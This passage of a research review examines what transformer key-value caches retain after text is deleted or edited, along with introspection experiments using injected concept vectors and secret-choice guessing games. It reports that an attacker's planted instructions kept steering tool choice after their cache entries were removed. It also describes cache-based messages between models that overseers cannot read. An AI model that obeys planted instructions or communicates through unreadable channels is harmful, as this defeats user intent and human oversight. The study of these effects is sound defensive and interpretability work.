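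Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million weights upward. But they started from models that had already been trained normally, so part of the gap may come from undoing what these models had learned. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation.

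### A third source of useful vectors

A real network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned at positions where it is needed will also run at positions where it isn't. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe this effect in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* and call it circuit sharing.

As in earlier research, Rofin and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Some squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet the earlier research had found that such networks represent them, though less reliably than the others. Rofin and colleagues measured how much each part of the training signal contributed to representing each square. For the squares with no effect, the direct contribution from predicting the next move was indistinguishable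 from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and circuit sharing appeared to contribute more.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap about six times as large as the one for GPT-2. The models learned parts of speech and other simple grammar about equally well either way. The gap may be larger partly because this myopic training was stricter. Wu and colleagues let the error at each position adjust the weights that turn earlier residual vectors into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues block that adjustment, so their myopic models get less training in what to pass on.

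### How far ahead the vectors reach

A vector at one position can often be used to predict tokens several places ahead, which looks like planning. Rofin and colleagues tested whether it is planning in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They trained a linear predictor to guess tokens up to five places ahead from a single vector, and identified the features of the vector that it relied on. They also removed features one at a time and measured whether each removal mainly affected the next token or later ones. The predictor relied more on features that mainly affected the next token. Much of the apparent planning therefore seems to come from breadcrumbs, which are features the model computes for the next token that also happen to help predict later ones.

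Gemma may still do some pre-caching. Some features had most of their effect on later tokens, and features related to programming and formal structure were especially common among them. A linear predictor that looks five tokens ahead could also miss a plan for the end of a sentence.

How far ahead the vectors can predict the output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with models trained on artificial problems. The researchers compressed the vectors that a model had computed before it wrote anything, and measured how much information they contained about each token of the output. For strings from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the first few tokens. For path-finding problems, the vectors also contained a good deal of information about later tokens. The researchers take this as evidence of planning. But if the prompt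 largely determines the right path, a vector that describes the prompt well will also predict the later steps, whether or not the model has worked them out.

### Why the dots help without training

The atomic numbers that DeepSeek V3 computes at the dots are not breadcrumbs, because predicting another dot in a row of dots doesn't require chemistry. Wu and colleagues report evidence that pre-caching is responsible for computation at filler tokens in their multiplication models, which were trained on padded inputs. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no special training with filler, but they may have learned from ordinary text to do preparatory work at uninformative tokens such as punctuation, and this may have carried over to the dots. Circuit sharing could also explain the computation, since the weights that look up tungsten's atomic number when an answer is due would also run at any dot after the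 question. Distinguishing between these explanations would probably require controlled training of a model that benefits from filler. The largest model in the myopic training experiments had 2.8 billion weights, and DeepSeek V3 has more than 200 times as many.

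## What the cache holds when text is removed or a past state is changed

In the transplant experiments, researchers built a cache that did not match its text. Working software creates similar mismatches when it drops part of the text but keeps cache entries that the network computed while that part was visible.

Suppose a model writes a passage A, then a summary B, then a continuation C. The software deletes A, along with its keys and values, as soon as B is complete, so C can attend only to B. But the network computed B's keys and values while A was visible, so they still depend on A in every layer except the first, where they come directly from B's own tokens. A fresh pass over B alone would give different keys and values. The proof that the cache adds nothing to the text doesn't cover this case, because it compares the cache with a fresh pass over the complete text.

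Suppose A is "13 × 5 = 65" in one run and "72 − 7 = 65" in another, and B is "The total is 65" in both. Once A is removed, the two runs have the same text. If the software recomputed B's entries, both runs would give the same probabilities for the next token. If it keeps the original entries, the probabilities can differ, and a model asked how it got 65 might do better than guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use this difference.

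### Summaries of deleted reasoning

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained open models to divide their reasoning into blocks and to write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. Blocks in the training data average about 1,150 tokens, and mementos about 194. When the model writes the marker that ends a memento, the software removes the block's keys and values from memory. From then on, the model can attend only to the question, the mementos and the block in progress. In most of the models tested, this reduced peak cache size by more than half but lowered accuracy somewhat. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the score of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights fell from 75.2 to 72.6 per cent.

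The researchers then tested whether a memento's cache entries contribute anything beyond its words. They ran an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, already trained to write mementos, on AIME 2024. In normal operation, the software kept each memento's entries as the network had first computed them. In the restart condition, it discarded the cache after every memento and computed a new one from the question and the mementos alone, which changed the mementos' keys and values but not their words. Accuracy was 66.1 per cent in normal operation and 50.8 per cent in the restart condition.

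AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the higher figure comes from 64 attempts at each, the lower from 8. Chance variation between attempts is still unlikely to explain the 15-point drop, because even the lower figure's 240 attempts give a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. The text in the two conditions is the same only up to the first restart. After that, the model writes different blocks and mementos, so the drop includes all the later effects of the changed entries.

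Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the entries carry useful information from the deleted blocks. But the restart also differed from training, where every memento could attend to the block it summarised, though later tokens could not. Accuracy might have fallen only because the recomputed entries were unfamiliar, even if they held everything the model needed. Training also put little pressure on the model to write complete mementos, since the entries could make up for whatever the words left out. In the Delethink experiments, small reasoning models usually did about as well after restarting from the retained text alone. The drop therefore shows how much this model relies on entries computed with the block visible, and a model trained with restarts might rely on them less.

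A more informative control would recompute each memento's entries with a block from a different problem in context. The conditions would then resemble training, but the entries would lack the relevant content. The study doesn't report such a test.

Many servers save work by reusing cache entries for any request that begins with the same tokens. This is safe only if those tokens determine the entries, so the evaluation software for MEMENTO has to switch the feature off when it deletes blocks.

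### A passcode that the summary leaves out

To see what survives in the entries, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of finished reasoning texts and ran the network over them, with deleted blocks masked as usual. The wording of the mementos was already fixed, so it could not depend on the passcode. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the five digits from the keys and values at a memento. The table gives the percentage of digits the probe predicted correctly; guessing would give 10%.

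| Memento examined | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The one summarising the passcode's block | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| The next one, written after that block was gone | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| The one before the passcode's block | 10 | 10 |

A random five-digit number has about 16.6 bits of information. An accuracy of 65 per cent per digit implies that the cache entries of the first memento after the passcode hold at least 6 of those bits, while its words hold none. The second memento could not attend to the passcode's block, but it could attend to the first memento, whose entries depended on that block. On the second memento's entries, the probe's accuracy was close to chance in the fourth layer of the 8-billion-weight model (10.8 per cent) and reached 26.5 per cent in the last. This fits the rule that attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, since information about the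 passcode had to be passed on twice to reach the second memento.

The probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The passcode was unrelated to the mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a half-finished calculation would survive better or worse.

The researchers call the effect architectural because, in a four-layer toy model, the probe's accuracy stayed at 17 to 19 per cent while the model's task accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent. The architecture does allow B's entries to depend on A regardless of training. But how much a probe can read from those entries may still depend on the weights, and even the earliest version of the toy model tested had already learned most of its task.

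### Deleting a passage from the cache

The same dependence complicates removing a passage. A program that assembles documents for a model may discover, after the model has processed them all, that one is wrong or contains instructions planted by an attacker. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested removing only that passage's entries and moving the later ones up to close the gap.

The researchers used 822 questions about long documents that Qwen3 8B answered correctly until they inserted a misleading passage of 100 tokens. After the software removed the passage's cache entries, the model still answered 329 questions wrongly, and about half of those answers relied on the deleted passage. In another test, the model had to choose the right software tool for each of 100 tasks after reading an attacker's file that told it to choose a wrong one. With the file's entries removed, it still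 chose the attacker's tool in 53 cases. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary passages, because the researchers kept only cases where the inserted text had changed the model's answer.

Some errors seem to come from damage to the cache rather than leakage from the deleted text. In an artificial test, the text gave two different numbers for the same name, and the software deleted the earlier one. The model often answered with the remaining number plus others that matched neither of the original two.

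The paper's own method adds a small trained component to the model, which writes substitute entries for the deleted passage and leaves the later entries unchanged. Wrong answers fell from 329 to 94 on the document questions and from 72 to 14 on the tool choices. The later entries still reflect the deleted passage, but the substitutes partly cancel its effect on the answer. A model can therefore behave as if a passage had never been in its input while its cache still depends on it. To remove that dependence, the software has to recompute every entry after the passage.

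*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) examines what the later cache entries contain. In one example, the prompt includes an order's status and the rule that a customer may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Li changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed only the entries at that word. The models still gave the old decision. On a scale where 0 means the old decision and 1 the new, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.03. Recomputing all the entries after the status brought the score to 1.

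Li argues that the network computes the decision while processing the prompt and stores it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. To test this, he kept the status fixed and changed one word of the rule so that the opposite decision followed. Copying the later cache entries from one run to the other transferred nearly all of the change in the decision, while copying the entries at the changed word transferred almost none. The later entries therefore contain more than a copy of the status, but this control cannot distinguish a finished decision from a copy of the changed word.

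Li also claims that the status's own entries account for less than 1 per cent of the decision, but in his test on Mistral 7B they accounted for about 14 per cent. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the status alone was enough. Presumably the model attended to the new status as it reasoned and wrote the correct information into the text.

### Questions about the past

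If recomputation does more than disturb the model, it should help on questions where the old passage misleads and hurt on questions that need that passage. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this. One of its texts states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later line changes the creator to Stanton. The model should answer "Pixar" when asked who employs the creator, and "Dark Horse Comics" when asked the same question about the earlier records.

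The researchers hid the record naming Mignola as creator, so the model could no longer attend to it, and compared three versions of the remaining cache. The first kept the later entries unchanged. The second recomputed them with the old record hidden and every token at its original position. In the third, the software changed the entries' positions to close the gap but did not recompute their contents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 600 cases.

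| Model | Question about | Later entries kept | Recomputed | Only moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | the past | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | the present | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | the past | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | the present | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | the past | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | the present | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 |

When every record was visible, the models answered 86 to 97 per cent of the questions about the past correctly. Hiding the old record lowered accuracy by only 6 to 15 points as long as the later entries stayed in the cache. Recomputing those entries lowered it by another 20 to 41 points. Moving them made almost no difference, so a change of position did not cause the drop from recomputing.

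This is better evidence than MEMENTO's restart test that the entries carry specific content. Both Qwen models became better at questions about the present when recomputation removed the traces of the old record. (Llama's gain was small enough to be chance.) If recomputation had merely put the network into an unfamiliar state, accuracy should have fallen on these questions as well as on those about the past. In 520 of the 600 cases, the visible text still contained the answer to the question about the past, but it lacked the fact linking the two, in this example that Mignola was the creator. The later entries had evidently kept enough of that link to lead the model to the right name.

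A simpler task from the same study has the line "Duration = 12 hours" followed by "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". When the researchers hid the first line but kept the later cache entries, Qwen3 32B gave the complete answer, "18 hours", in 36 of 60 such cases. When they deleted the first line and recomputed the cache, it did so in 3.

### An internal edit behind an unchanged digit

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, changed a single number inside the network instead of the text. They asked Qwen3 4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. They then raised one value in the feed-forward part of the thirtieth of its 36 layers, at the last position before the answer, from about −9.9 to −8.0. The model still wrote "1" as the first digit. They removed the edit before the network processed that digit, and the model then wrote "5", making 15.

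When the network chose the second digit, the text was the same in both runs and no edit was active, so the difference between the runs had to come through the cache. Because the edit came after attention in the thirtieth layer, it could affect stored keys and values only in the six layers above. Replacing those entries with the ones from the other run exactly reproduced the other run's continuation, in both directions. This had to happen because nothing else the network could read differed between the runs. In partial swaps, entries from two of the six layers, the thirty-third and thirty-fourth, accounted for about 68 per cent of the change in the log-odds between 7 and 5. Swapping only the values in those two layers had a much larger effect than swapping only the keys.

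This example is rare, and Huang and Liu chose it after seeing that the answer had switched. On this prompt, the unedited model favoured 7 over 5 by only about 1.5 to 1, and the edit shifted the odds slightly in favour of 5. Among the eighteen prompts they tried, the typical odds of 17 over 15 were several hundred million to one. On a new prompt, an edit in the same place lowered the odds of 7 over 5 from about 56,000 to 1 to about 39,000 to 1, and the answer stayed 17. An influence can therefore pass through the cache without visibly changing what the model writes.

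### Caches passed between models

Some developers now use the cache to pass messages between language models. Models that work on a task together usually exchange written messages, but a survey by Liu (2026), *Beyond Tokens*, covers eighteen methods that send internal vectors instead. In KVComm, Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS, among others, one model passes its keys and values to another, which continues as if it had already read the sender's text. Liu distinguishes these messages from ordinary cache sharing, which only saves the receiver the work of processing text it could have read for itself. The main drawback, Liu notes, is that people can't read such messages to check what the models are doing.

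If the receiver has the same weights as the sender and gets its full text, the cache is redundant in the usual sense. It is not redundant if the sender withholds the text or if the receiver has different weights, because different weights would produce different entries from the same text. Zhou and colleagues gave models caches that closely related models had computed from the same text. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on questions about current facts fell from 84.2 to 76.2 per cent when it used the cache of its base version, the model before instruction training. Qwen3.8 27B's accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.9 per cent with a cache from its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B.

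### The exact condition

Take the model that reads the cache, with its weights fixed. Let X be the text it still has, C the cache, and H everything else that went into computing C, such as a deleted passage, an edit or another model's weights. The cache carries information that the remaining text does not exactly when

I(H; C | X) > 0,

which means that at least two possible histories fit the same remaining text but lead to different entries. When the software keeps the whole text, nobody has altered the states and the same model computed them, there is no such H, and the quantity is zero apart from rounding.

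Entries can differ from those of a fresh pass without meeting this condition. Suppose a company puts the same instruction at the start of every conversation and deletes it after the first reply, keeping the entries for that reply. The instruction still influences later replies through the cache, but because it never varies, someone who knows how the service works learns nothing new from the entries. One can test whether a cache influences the reply by rebuilding it from the remaining text and checking whether the probabilities change by more than rounding would explain. Testing whether it carries information requires varying the history while keeping the remaining text fixed, as in the passcode experiment.

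Whether a cache can be recomputed also depends on which text has been saved. A complete copy of a MEMENTO model's output, including the deleted blocks, is enough to rebuild its cache exactly, apart from rounding, because markers in the text determine when each block is removed. The model can no longer attend to those blocks, so its next prediction can use information the summaries left out only if the surviving cache entries hold it. In Huang and Liu's experiment, even the complete transcript is not enough to rebuild the cache, because the text up to the first digit is the same with or without the edit.

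## Whether a model can report what it was computing earlier

A past state can change what a model writes even when the model cannot describe that state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models about patterns he had added to their internal states. In one case the pattern represented "ocean", and the model answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

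Neither of the earlier experiments tested whether the model could accurately report a state held in its cache. In one, a probe could read a passcode from a memento's cache entries, so the passcode was available to later steps, though it may not have affected them. In the other, transplanting the cache at a row of dots changed DeepSeek V3's answers, so those states did affect its output.

### Which earlier states are within reach

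Attention gives later positions access to keys and values from every layer, so the design does not rule out such reports. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued this in a 2025 post by counting routes, and Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, later put the argument into a prompt. A result that has to rise n layers and move m positions can do so in any order, which gives

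C(m + n, n)

routes. For 10 layers and 20 positions, that is about 30 million. Janus is right that models could in principle have access to their earlier states, but a single route would be enough to prove it. The number of routes tells us nothing about what a trained network sends along them.

Later steps cannot read the final probabilities, because the sampler passes on only the chosen token. They can make little use of what the top layers computed, because attention never carries information from higher layers to lower ones. If a model reports that it was about to write "dog" when the sampler drew "cat", it must therefore rely mostly on traces from lower layers or work out again what it would have written.

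### Adding a concept

A report is hard to check when nobody knows what the model was computing, so Lindsey planted a known state. To get a vector for bread, he ran the model on "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

During a test, the software adds a multiple of v to the residual vector h at one layer:

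h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength. The layers above process h′ like any other vector, and the keys and values they compute depend on it. If α is large enough, the model starts to write about bread.

In the basic test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. At the best combination of layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The success rate may be slightly too high because it is the best result across combinations, each tested in 50 trials.

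The vector also stayed active while the model answered, so the model could have succeeded by reacting to something still happening in the network, without looking back at an earlier state.

### A word put into the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments depends more clearly on earlier computation. He showed the model a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Models usually called it an accident. When he added the vector for the unrelated word at the words of the sentence, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

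The visible text was the same with and without the vector. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, Lindsey found that a vector for a different random word had less effect, and that adding the matching vector only at the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended on states from before the reply. The effect was strongest when the vector was added slightly over halfway up the network. The best layer for detecting injections, about two thirds of the way up, was not effective here, so the two tests probably involve different mechanisms.

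The claim that the model meant to say "bread" is false, because Lindsey typed the word. The network has no record of who chose a token, so it can at best judge whether it was likely to write the word. We would therefore expect the model to say it meant a word that a person typed, if that was the word it was most likely to write, and to deny meaning a very unlikely word that the sampler drew.

That judgement does not require a stored prediction either. When asked, the model could look back at the sentence and work out which word the sentence suggests, and the added vector might make the sentence seem to be about bread. Opus 4.1 could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector had not replaced the words, but it may have changed what the model associated with them.

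Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, also found that models can report when someone else has filled in their reply. They traced these reports to a mechanism that becomes active only shortly before the model gives its verdict. This suggests that the model judges the reply when asked, rather than storing a label when the reply arrives.

Models also react to unlikely words without being asked. The same study had five models, with 27 to 72 billion weights, read their own and each other's replies to the same prompts. Each model's next-token probabilities were most concentrated when it read its own replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal measure of how unlikely the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions. The network thus retains some information about those predictions, even though it never receives the final probabilities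 as input.

### Steering that ends before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed the most direct test of the cached route. They used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 only while the cache was being built for the first user message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. The text was the same with or without steering, and the vector was no longer active, so any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

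With a plain prompt, steering barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2 per cent without steering and 0.3 per cent with it. The researchers then added a document containing Janus's argument and the summary of Lindsey's study. This time the probability was 0.8 per cent without steering and 39.9 per cent with it. If half of the trials involve steering, an answer with these rates provides about 0.2 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether a trial involved steering.

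The effect of the document is hard to interpret. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as the correct description. When the question was only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, a block of meaningless filler text produced the best result, 84 per cent accuracy against 50 for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The document evidently did not work simply by teaching the model where to look for the intervention. A model could also answer the question about salience correctly just because the concept was still prominent, without detecting any intervention.

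The logit lens showed a stronger signal inside the Qwen model than in its answers. With steering, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Training that teaches models to deny having thoughts could explain this drop. Macar, Yang and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals from the internal states of Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

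Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to see which number it favoured. With the explanatory document, this gave 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept they had added. Under the best prompt it gave 1.66 bits, and the model identified programming almost every time but never cats or bread. The researchers shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to write the concept's name would not have been enough to pick out the right number.

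### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's basic test with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen3 235B gave 4,733 wrong names, of which 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3 per cent.

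| Model | When the vector was active | Reported an injection, with vector | Without vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | question and answer | about 20% (and named it) | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer | question and answer | 53.9% (13.9% named it at the best layer for naming) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | question and answer | 31.7% (12.9% named it) | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, plain prompt | first turn only | 0.3% | 0.2% |
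| Qwen2.5 32B, with document | first turn only | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The figures for the two largest models exclude garbled and off-topic responses, which were common at some settings. The figures for Qwen2.5 are average probabilities of "yes".

When the models guessed wrong, they mostly named common, concrete and pleasant things unrelated to what the researchers had injected, which suggests they didn't know what it was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content, and that they guess correctly mainly because the vector makes them more likely to write the right word. Correct names also came later in the response than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, they appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for the wrong guess "apple".

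In another experiment on Qwen3, the researchers stopped adding the vector at the end of the user's question. Detection stayed about the same, but the model mentioned the concept less often. They take this as more evidence that detecting and naming are separate. But the drop was clear only for injections at layer 50 and above. At layers 20 to 35, where their other controls gave the best evidence of real detection, the model mentioned the concept about as often as before, so some information about the concept evidently survived in the cache.

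"Content-agnostic" describes what these models can say about an injection, but whether they detect it depends on its content. In Macar and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, the model detected the vector for "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and the one for "monuments" in none. They also found that detecting and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms.

### Objections and controls

The simplest objection, that the models are guessing, cannot explain why the models in the table had almost no false alarms. The base version of Gemma, before chat training, probably was guessing. It reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without a vector, about as often as in trials with one.

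A vector might also make the network more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" on 20 other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In the cache experiment, steering hardly changed answers to clear factual questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But steering raised "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

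Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the original more closely. At one setting, Qwen3 reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and answered in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about its own injected thoughts. At many other layers, however, it reported an injection into a different model just as often. Some of the detections therefore probably reflect a bias towards "yes", which would make the headline rates too high. Macar and colleagues found evidence that bias is not the whole explanation. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and added the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model detected both injections. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, it should have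 detected at most one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections but question what they detect. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual, without being able to tell an altered internal state from strange text. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not include prompt-only trials.

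Singh and colleagues also hold that introspection in a strong sense requires the network to represent its own states as states. A simple rule that reported tampering whenever a vector became too long would detect many injections without meeting this requirement. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma is more complex but looks somewhat similar. Many internal features each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction, and together they switch off others that would make the model answer "no". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead traces such reports to a small set of attention heads that recurs in three model families. In Gemma, removing whole attention layers had little effect, probably because the vector was still active where the model formed its answer, so attention did not need to bring in anything from earlier positions.

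Confabulation is harder to rule out. Lindsey's controls support the model's initial detection of a concept and its naming of that concept, but not the descriptions it adds, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense". Opus 4.1 also explained why "bread" had come to mind, although it had never chosen the word.

### Reports and recomputable states

These objections matter less for the question of what passes between steps. If the vector is gone by the time an alarm goes off, even a crude alarm needs information from the earlier step. In the cache experiment, the information reached the later step and changed the answer, whether or not the network represented it as one of its own past states.

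It is less clear that models can report ordinary computations that nobody has planted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study it describes, Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Both studies concern lasting dispositions more than what a model computed a moment ago. Singh and colleagues re-examined tasks that required models to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

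In an ordinary run, the text determines every internal state, so an outsider with the weights can recompute anything the model might report. No unaltered model can therefore have "privileged access" in the sense of information that the text and weights together do not provide. Song and colleagues propose a more useful test, which Lindsey also favours, under which a model has privileged access if its report is more reliable than anything an outsider could find out with equal or less computation. A cached state could give the model an advantage by this standard, because the model can look up a result that the outsider must recompute.

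## Whether a model can hold a choice it has not written down

In the introspection experiments, researchers planted a state in the network and asked the model about it. Guessing games instead test a state the model is supposed to have formed itself. A user asks the model to think of a secret number or object, and the model replies that it has one in mind.

In twenty questions, one player picks an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a language model generates the object only when it reveals it. If someone regenerates the reveal, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. They compare this to a superposition, in which every object consistent with the answers so far is still possible and each new answer rules some out. They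 don't mean that the network necessarily represents this set anywhere. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, likens it to a variant told by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the people answering have not agreed on an object and each only has to avoid contradicting earlier answers.

### What the architecture allows

A transformer could choose a number early. It could compute 7 at the words "Got it, I have a number" and store it there for later positions to use, much as DeepSeek V3 did with atomic numbers at rows of dots.

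However, the text determines whatever the network stores. If X is the transcript up to the acknowledgement and s is the secret number, then

s = f(X),

where f depends only on the weights. Two games with the same transcript must therefore have the same secret, apart from any effect of rounding. A person can think of 3 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday after exactly the same conversation. A model can't, because the sampler's draw leaves no trace except the chosen token.

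The model could still vary its secret by using its own wording. If the sampler produced "Got it!" in one game and "Okay, ready" in another, the network could go on to compute 3 in the first game and 7 in the second. The user would have no way of telling which number went with which phrase, although anyone with the weights could work it out. If the experimenter writes the acknowledgement, even this source of variety disappears. (Hidden reasoning that stays in the input counts as part of X, and cache entries kept from deleted text are an exception to the rule.)

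### Adding up the "yes" answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simple rule. The user asks the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10, a fixed reply says that it has done so, and the user asks whether the number is i. Each of the ten possible questions gets 200 separate trials. If the player has a number x before the question arrives, and answers honestly, then

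P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1.

Seven models had a sum of exactly 0, among them GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of GPT-4o. They said "no" to every number in all 2,000 trials. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, Llama 3.1 8B 0.98 and Llama 3.1 405B 1.195. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came to 1.085. (The paper also prints −0.005 for o1-mini, which is impossible for a sum of frequencies.)

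A sum of 0 shows that no hidden number determines the answers in the way the rules require. It is weaker evidence that the network contains no such number, since a model that had chosen 7 might still answer "no" when asked about 7. Any single guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so a model that always gives the more likely answer will always say "no".

A sum near 1 proves even less, because a model could produce it without ever having picked a number. If the model had learned exactly how often people pick each number in this game, it could answer "yes" to each question with that frequency, and the probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1. Ordinary training encourages roughly this behavior. The same opening words can precede any choice by a human player, so the best prediction spreads the probability over all the numbers.

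With a fixed transcript, a model that had made a choice should answer "yes" to one number almost every time and "no" to the other nine. GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent, to 8 in 12.5 per cent, and occasionally to five other numbers. The total of its "yes" rates, 1.085, therefore came from several partial preferences.

One could object that identical requests to a commercial service don't always produce identical internal states, as Huang and colleagues' data suggest. In one test, they limited the sampler to the fewest top tokens whose combined probability reached 10 per cent. For a yes-or-no answer, this leaves a single candidate, so every repetition should have given the same result. But the model said "yes" to 7 only 82 per cent of the time. Perhaps rounding or some other difference between servers led it to a new number in each trial.

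The sum rule can test this explanation, because it holds even if the number varies from trial to trial. It should also hold however many numbers there are to choose from. For the same version of GPT-4o, it did not:

| Highest number allowed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of "yes" rates | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

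With three numbers to choose from, the model output "yes" for more than two of them on average. With ten numbers, the average was close to 1 by coincidence.

### Asking again after every turn

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's supposed choice through a whole game. They told the model to secretly pick one of ten numbers or one of ten objects, and a second model asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and used it to ask the first model which item it had picked. They then continued the original game without that question.

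GPT-4o's reported number changed in 43 per cent of turns and its reported object in 23 per cent. Every game had at least one change. The temperature was 0, so the changes didn't come from random sampling. The only intended difference between one copy and the next was another question and answer in the text.

Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief about its target. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that the model had no target to begin with. Each new question changes the text, and the model gives whatever answer now seems most likely. A model without a fixed target sometimes has to switch items, because its own replies may have ruled out the one it would have named before.

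To check this, he ran a similar game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and read their probabilities directly rather than sampling answers. When told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply "DONE", the models spread their answers across the ten options, and the answers changed over the game much as in Luo and colleagues' experiment. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9 per cent of the probability on that option, and the changes almost disappeared. In another version, the sampler picked an option and the software added it to the conversation. The model then kept that option in about 99 per cent of cases.

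Shkolnikov argues that no choice specific to one run can exist before the answer, because every run has the same transcript and therefore the same state. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a choice that is the same in every run. The spread of probabilities over the ten options is evidence against such a choice. The models could keep a secret for several turns once it was in the text.

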